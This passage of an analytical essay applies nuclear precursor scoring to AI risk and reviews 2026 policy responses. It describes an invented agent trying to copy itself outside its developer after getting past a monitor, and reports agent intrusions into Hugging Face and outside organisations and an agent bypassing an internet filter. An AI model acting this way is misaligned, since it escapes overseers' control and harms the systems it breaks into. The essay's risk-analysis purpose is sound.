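In the analysis, they take the failures that occurred and enter them in a risk model, which sets out the sequences of further failures that could damage the reactor's core. They then calculate the conditional core damage probability:

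score = P(core damage | the event that occurred)

If the pumps that normally supply cooling water fail, for instance, the score is the chance that the backup systems would fail too. Some faults cause no event, such as a backup generator that nobody realises is broken. For these, staff calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event with a score of at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one with a score of at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor. In the late 1990s, the NRC (1999) set itself a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

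According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose is to estimate the risk from all American reactors over a period, not from each plant. One way is to add up the scores, which gives the number of core-damaging accidents that such events would cause on average. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports how many events exceeded each threshold between 1969 and 2005. The table shows the lowest and highest possible totals based on these counts.

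| Chance of core damage | Events | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.01 |
| All precursors | 262 | about 0.36 | about 3.6 |

The United States had one core-damaging accident at a commercial power reactor in those years, at Three Mile Island, and a count of one is within this range. But the range is too wide for this to be a strict test, and Three Mile Island is presumably one of the three events in the top row.

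Those three events make up about five-sixths of either total. The NRC had evaluated 63,005 events and conditions, and a plain count would have weighted them all equally. The worst events have also become rarer. A later ten-year NRC review lists 138 precursors but dates the most recent significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

A precursor score falls between harm-showing and cause-showing indicators. It can be high when nobody has been hurt, but it is based on something that actually went wrong at a plant.

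### A precursor score for AI

In an invented case, an AI agent tries to copy itself to computers outside the company that built it. Four barriers could stop it: training that should keep it from trying, a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, a network cut off from the internet, and staff who can find and shut down any copies. The training fails and the monitor misses the attempt, but the isolated network stops the agent.

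Suppose the network would have failed with probability 0.1 and the staff with probability 0.01. If the two are independent, the score is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

An incident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe would barely meet the NRC's standard for a significant precursor. An incident database would record it as one event at most, and might leave it out because nobody was harmed. Yet it would add ten times as much to the expected number of catastrophes as a thousand minor incidents that each had a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to one.

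#### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the failure of one barrier doesn't make failure of the other more likely. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(staff fail) × P(network fails, given that staff fail)

If the network fails in half the cases where the staff fail, the score is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. If it fails in all of them, the score is 1 in 100, which is ten times the original estimate.

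AI safeguards may well fail together. An agent clever enough to fool a monitor may also be good at hiding from staff. If a company uses the same model as both agent and monitor, the two may have the same blind spots. Copies of one model can misbehave together, and about 700 agents took part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The two failures that have already happened are also evidence about the remaining barriers, because if a skilled agent caused them, a figure of 0.1 from ordinary testing may be far too low.

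#### Why the probabilities are missing

Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they broadly agree on the ways a core can overheat. AI developers replace their models within months, so the record on one model may not apply to the next. Unlike pump failures, AI failures can also be caused deliberately, by people who search for a model's weakest safeguard in order to misuse it. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

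Companies haven't settled how much risk is acceptable either. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse.

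Without tested probabilities, a score for the invented case would be little more than a guess. If the network's chance of failure were between 0.03 and 0.3 and the staff's between 0.001 and 0.1, the score could be anywhere from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 100. Companies could still report which barriers failed and which held. Even a rough record would distinguish an event that only one barrier stopped from one that any of three would have stopped.

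### Rules that wait for confirmed harm

Many reporting rules would miss the invented case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act and California's law on the most powerful models, and concluded that both usually require a harmful outcome before a company has to report anything. Under the California law, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The paper found one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

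The developer may never learn whether such a theft hurt anyone, because the harm would happen elsewhere. People who could observe it, such as doctors or police officers, may have no way to trace it to the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that some events should trigger an immediate report. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

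One framework with eight criteria, applied to ten cases, classed five as needing international action and two as needing an alert, and discarded three. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens, which criminals could have used to take over accounts. Little harm had occurred, so a rule that required harm would probably not have triggered an alert.

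Near misses are also hard to classify under the framework. It excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had stopped, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If AI did help the suspects, the framework excluded one of the most important warnings in the set. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Their criticism of the two laws is based on the legal texts, so it doesn't show how often companies have failed to report a serious event.

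Some harms are also ongoing, so there is no single moment to report them. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required a report whenever such harm was present would require one every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. AI companies would first have to agree on definitions and publish regular figures, so that regulators could tell an unusual rise from the normal level.

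### How much evidence to wait for

Researchers who favour evidence-based policy worry that governments will write rules for imagined dangers and neglect real ones. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued that AI policy should be based on evidence and should help to produce it. They recommended testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards, protecting outside researchers who look for faults and requiring companies to disclose more. Many of the same researchers proposed in 2024 that governments decide in advance how to respond to particular findings, including new capabilities as well as proven harms.

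Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the wider movement in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is essential but argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to release. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues proposed that governments start with rules that generate information, such as requirements for model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

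Both groups would therefore begin with many of the same rules. They disagree more about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. A rule that restricts what companies may build could delay useful products for no benefit, but a government that waits for proof may act too late. A rule that only requires disclosure does much less harm if the danger turns out to be small, so governments need less evidence to justify it.

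The cost of waiting depends partly on how fast the technology changes. Suppose that a capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons, and that the yearly total of harm arrives twelve months late. The lag formula from the pandemic example gives:

2^(12/4) = 2^3 = 8

By the time officials read the total, the capability has grown eightfold. With a three-month delay, it would have grown about 1.7-fold. Harm may not grow as fast, but officials can't tell from a year-old total whether existing safeguards still work on the newer systems.

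Karnofsky proposes that companies commit to specific safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous capability, and delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. He suggests checking for the capability with "limit evals", the hardest tests of it that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help someone make a real weapon, but Karnofsky argues that companies should act as if it could, because no practical test could settle the question.

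## How laws, companies and the public have responded to AI harm and to AI capability

Governments and AI companies have already acted on signs of both harm and capability, and they have usually said why. Their stated reasons need checking, because a politician who already wanted a law may name a victim to help pass it, and a company may describe a commercial decision as a safety measure. Comparing dates helps somewhat in checking these reasons, as it did with ozone.

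### From chatbot deaths to a California law

The clearest response to harm followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, that October. In January 2025, the California state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker proposed Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots. Many people opposed it at first, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but it gained support after the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. The bill also gained support from a leak showing that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children.

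Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature in August 2025, after he learned of Raine's death, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. In his office's statement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), he referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech".

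Companies must now disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI system, remind minors to take breaks, and follow a set procedure when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Families can sue companies that break the rules. Padilla's office calls the law the first of its kind, although New York had passed a narrower one that May.

Raine's death can't explain why the senators proposed the bill in January, but it can explain why other legislators came to support it. Nobody had an official count of such deaths, so the two deaths were focusing events rather than an indicator. Legislators didn't wait for a court to decide whether a chatbot had caused either death.

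Companies changed their products in the same months. On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI described its plans for better safeguards, citing "recent heartbreaking cases", and it introduced parental controls about a month later. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots in September 2025. In November, after questions from journalists and regulators, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A lawsuit over one family's loss is expensive for a company, unlike an entry in an incident database, so the companies may have been responding to liability as much as to the deaths.

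### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also written a cause-showing measure, the amount of computation used in training, into AI rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold.

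A developer can estimate the number before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 calculations, just over the European limit.

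The choice of number matters less than it seems to, because at the recent growth rate of training compute, leading models cross the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The European Commission can therefore change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

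These laws require developers who exceed a compute threshold to test and disclose, but they don't limit how much compute a developer may use. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricted the chemicals themselves. Thresholds can also be short-lived. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on models above 10^26 calculations, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025.

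### Four bills on one governor's desk

In the ozone, nuclear and climate cases, the effect of visible harm can't be separated from the effect of a cheap remedy. California's legislature has passed AI bills both where harm was visible and where it wasn't, and in each group some bills had a cheap remedy and some didn't.

| | Mostly disclosure and basic safeguards | Heavier restrictions |
|---|---|---|
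| Catastrophe that has not happened | SB 53: signed, 2025 | SB 1047: vetoed, 2024 |
| Harm to children already reported | SB 243: signed, 2025 | AB 1064: vetoed, 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and let the state sue over serious harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a threshold based on size could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so the threshold was probably not his main objection.

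AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom argued that the bill might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots, and vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.

In both rows, Newsom signed the less burdensome bill and rejected the more burdensome one. People who think remedies matter more than indicators would expect this. But these are four well-known bills and one governor, from a state where many AI companies are based, and knowing that he signed a bill makes it easier to classify it as less burdensome. The legislature passed all four, so reported deaths and feared catastrophes were each enough to persuade most of its members. Visible harm may also have produced a stronger remedy, since families can sue under SB 243 but only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB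 53.

### Company thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a particular capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

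On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet tighter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

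This is the best example of a capability finding that led to restraint. OpenAI still released the model, but restricted who could use which abilities. It set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself. Companies can also drop such commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

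Even Astra is not purely a case of acting on capability, because OpenAI issued its warning less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What followed the agent intrusions

Harm and capability were in the news together throughout the summer of 2026.

| Date | Event | Main signal |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Harm |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches by its models | Harm |
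| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may be Critical | Capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Both |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports halting outside cyber tests and pausing riskier training | Harm |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace | Mostly capability |
| 20–25 September | An agent gets round an internet filter; OpenAI pauses more work | Near miss |
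| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Failed safety test |

In August, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's measures lasted several weeks and directly addressed the kind of testing in which its models had breached outside organisations.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after a smaller event, in which an agent in training got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If the filter bypass prompted the pause, OpenAI responded more strongly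 to an event that apparently hurt nobody than it had to the Hugging Face intrusion. The earlier intrusions may have made OpenAI more cautious.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was based on internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it. These results concern whether a safeguard works, so they are closer to the leading indicators that chemical plants use than to a capability score.

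Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relied largely on evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, a process he said "is starting to happen across the industry". Days later, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Employees of AI companies had made a similar argument in an open letter in July. Amodei's readers had also been hearing about rogue agents for two months, so it isn't clear from timing alone whether that news or the evidence of faster research persuaded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to agree with him. Researchers might learn more by studying companies whose models improved as fast but had no known intrusions.

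It is just as hard to tell what prompted government investigations. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, though the timing of the confirmation could make it look like a response to the intrusions. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, opened in September, was explicitly about the Hugging Face attack.

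### Do warnings about catastrophe distract from present harm?

People who study today's AI harms have often complained that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

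Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

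Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Every group in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051) after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so about three or four results would pass the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

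The experiments show that one kind of warning need not distract readers from the other. They can't show whether it distracts a parliament with limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about regulators' attention and research funding. The experiments also used headlines that told stories, not indicators. Nobody has yet shown one group a capability chart and a comparable group a harm figure, then asked each which rules it would accept.

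Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined which messages get people involved. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found more concern when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health, and say their own message testing supports this. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have practical experience of these messages and a stake in the answer.

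### Polls before and after July 2026

If the intrusions changed public opinion, polls should show a rise in concern after July. Three American polls included a question on whether AI was developing too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll of voters from January. YouGov (2026) asked adults in May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives results from late September.

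| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The highest figure comes from before the intrusions, but pollsters word questions and choose samples differently, so the apparent fall between May and September may not be real.

Comparing polls from one organisation gives better evidence. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing share of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the end of September, after the intrusions, Quinnipiac put that share at 53 percent and called it little changed. The polls could still have missed a modest shift, because when two polls each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference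 between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points.

The September respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous agents doing so (33 percent), even after a summer of news about agents. Specific fears may have changed more than general opinion. In an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how much of the concern about hacking was new.

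YouGov reached a different conclusion from Quinnipiac in its September results, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politics also seems to affect how people interpret the same events. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

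Most of the longer rise in concern came before 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, just before the intrusions, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A capability that people could try for themselves may therefore have worried them more than any report of harm. Expectations of future harm matter too. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent a year earlier.

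### Public support and the White House

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In October, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61 percent of Republicans, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) that the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies. The newspaper linked the sharper debate over regulation to companies' disclosures of cyberattacks by their AI agents.

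Trump has refused to slow AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he fears slowing down would give China an advantage. American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol similarly argued against acting without China. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce, in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors.

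By then, the president had heard about intrusions, rapid gains in capability and calls for restraint from the heads of leading companies, but he still did not support binding limits. This is evidence against the idea that a clear enough signal of harm or capability will by itself produce regulation. The accord might not have existed without the summer's events, but it left the companies largely in charge of their own safeguards.

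Voters have not yet forced him to change course either. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job, and those who chose one split almost evenly. Politicians therefore have no obvious reason to expect a tougher position on AI to win many votes.

Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, have become a more immediate election issue. In the Georgia poll, 61 percent opposed building more of them, and opponents cited the environment, water and electricity use, and the quality of life nearby. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October national poll, says that data centres are an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan and that some Republican candidates have distanced themselves from Trump's support for them. Residents can see a data centre from the road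 and check their electricity bills for its effect, and a local official can refuse the building permit.
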